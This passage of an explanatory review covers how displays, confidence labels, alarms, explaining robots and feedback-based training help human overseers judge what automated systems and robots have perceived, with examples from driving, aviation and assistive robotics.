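The experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues do not settle whether such screens correct drivers' beliefs about what the car perceives or lead drivers to overestimate it. Two involved self-driving cars, and in one of these the display included what the car perceived. Participants in both watched the car and never had to intervene. One of the studies found no improvement in situation awareness. A better test would hide a few real objects from the software and measure how soon drivers took over, with and without the screen.

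### Showing how sure the system is

A display can also show how confident a machine is in what it has detected or decided. In theory, this lets an overseer save careful checking for doubtful cases, but people often use the information without benefiting from it.

The student experiment also tested confidence labels. For 67 of the 131 students, the adviser labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did pay attention to them. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

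A low-confidence label helps only if the person can do better than the machine on those cases. Suppose advice marked "somewhat confident" is right 60% of the time. With only two options, a student who always rejects it will be right 40% of the time and would do better to always accept it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a similar problem in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Displays of the system's changing confidence made the pilots less likely to follow its advice blindly, but many simply disagreed with it whenever confidence was low.

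The format in which a system reports its certainty may matter less than one would expect. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, with help from an automated aid. The aid gave its certainty as a rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid. A likelihood ratio is the input an overseer needs for Bayes' rule, but people seem unlikely to apply the rule just because they have that input.

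A display that identifies the specific cause of a system's uncertainty may be more useful than one that shows only "somewhat confident", because the operator knows what to check. In some vehicle experiments, people accepted more correct advice when the display showed, for example, that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was uncertain.

Graded alarms have outperformed simple on-off alarms in some studies, probably because they help people judge how likely a real problem is. The NTSB recommended something similar for controllers, whose conflict alerts sounded the same for mild and severe conflicts. An FAA manager testified that available software could vary the sound or colour according to which of three detection methods had triggered the alert. But the three methods detect different kinds of conflict, so controllers could not necessarily judge how serious a conflict was from the sound.

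### Robots that explain what they have missed

With a display, the overseer has to spot any mismatch between the machine's model of the world and their own. Some recent robots can help the overseer find mismatches through conversation. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm, designed for people with severe motor impairments.

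A user might ask why the robot cannot pick up a greenish cup. A language model then compares the question with the robot's own records in four steps:

1. It looks for the object in the robot's database. If the object is absent, the robot does not know that kind of object at all.
2. It checks whether the robot can already do what the user wants. If so, there was no real disagreement.
3. It looks for the object in the robot's record of its current surroundings. If the cup is missing, the robot has not detected it.
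4. It checks whether something is blocking the action. For example, the robot may believe that a microwave is closed and must be opened first. If nothing is blocking it, the robot has never learned the action.

These steps let the user distinguish mistakes that would otherwise look identical, since all the user sees from the wheelchair is an arm that does not move. The user can then correct the robot. If the robot has missed the cup, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or add the cup to its records because the user says it is there.

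The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object. It was right 79% of the time about unmet conditions for an action and 78% when it suggested how to recover. A language model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records could describe the picture but not what the robot had registered, and it did considerably worse on every test.

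Many of the mistaken explanations came from translation errors. For example, the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the figure from 79% to 92%. Until someone finds such an error, a user may hear a fluent explanation of a belief the robot does not hold.

Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the robot better or recover from failures faster. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers, and although they agreed closely, outside graders would be more convincing. The user also has to notice a problem before asking about it. This works when an arm fails to move, but the user may have no reason to ask when a robot is about to drive into something it has not detected. A mistaken user can also overwrite a correct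 record, much as the remote agent in Austin gave the Waymo car a wrong answer about the school bus.

The MIRIAM system answered operators' questions about drones and underwater vehicles that appeared only as dots on their screens. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) report that its explanations marginally improved operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. They also note that constant explanation may repeat what operators already know.

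### Practice with feedback

Overseers can also learn how far to trust a report by comparing many reports with the truth. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviews research in which people learn the correct answer after each case. This feedback helps them identify reliable sources and judge both their own accuracy and an AI system's. Thellman and Ziemke's curtain experiments suggest that people learn more from watching a robot succeed or fail than from reading a statement about its senses.

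Controllers seldom get this feedback at work, but trainers can provide it by replaying real exchanges alongside the radar picture or by asking crews afterwards which aircraft they had been watching.

Training has to include failures on purpose. If a car misses 1 in 50 stationary objects, a trainee would need to watch about 150 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. A simulator can show ten misses in an afternoon, but trainees may then think misses are common and stop using a helpful system. Trainers can reduce this risk by stating the real failure rate and using the staged cases to teach the conditions in which failures occur. Trainees would also need new cases after each software update.
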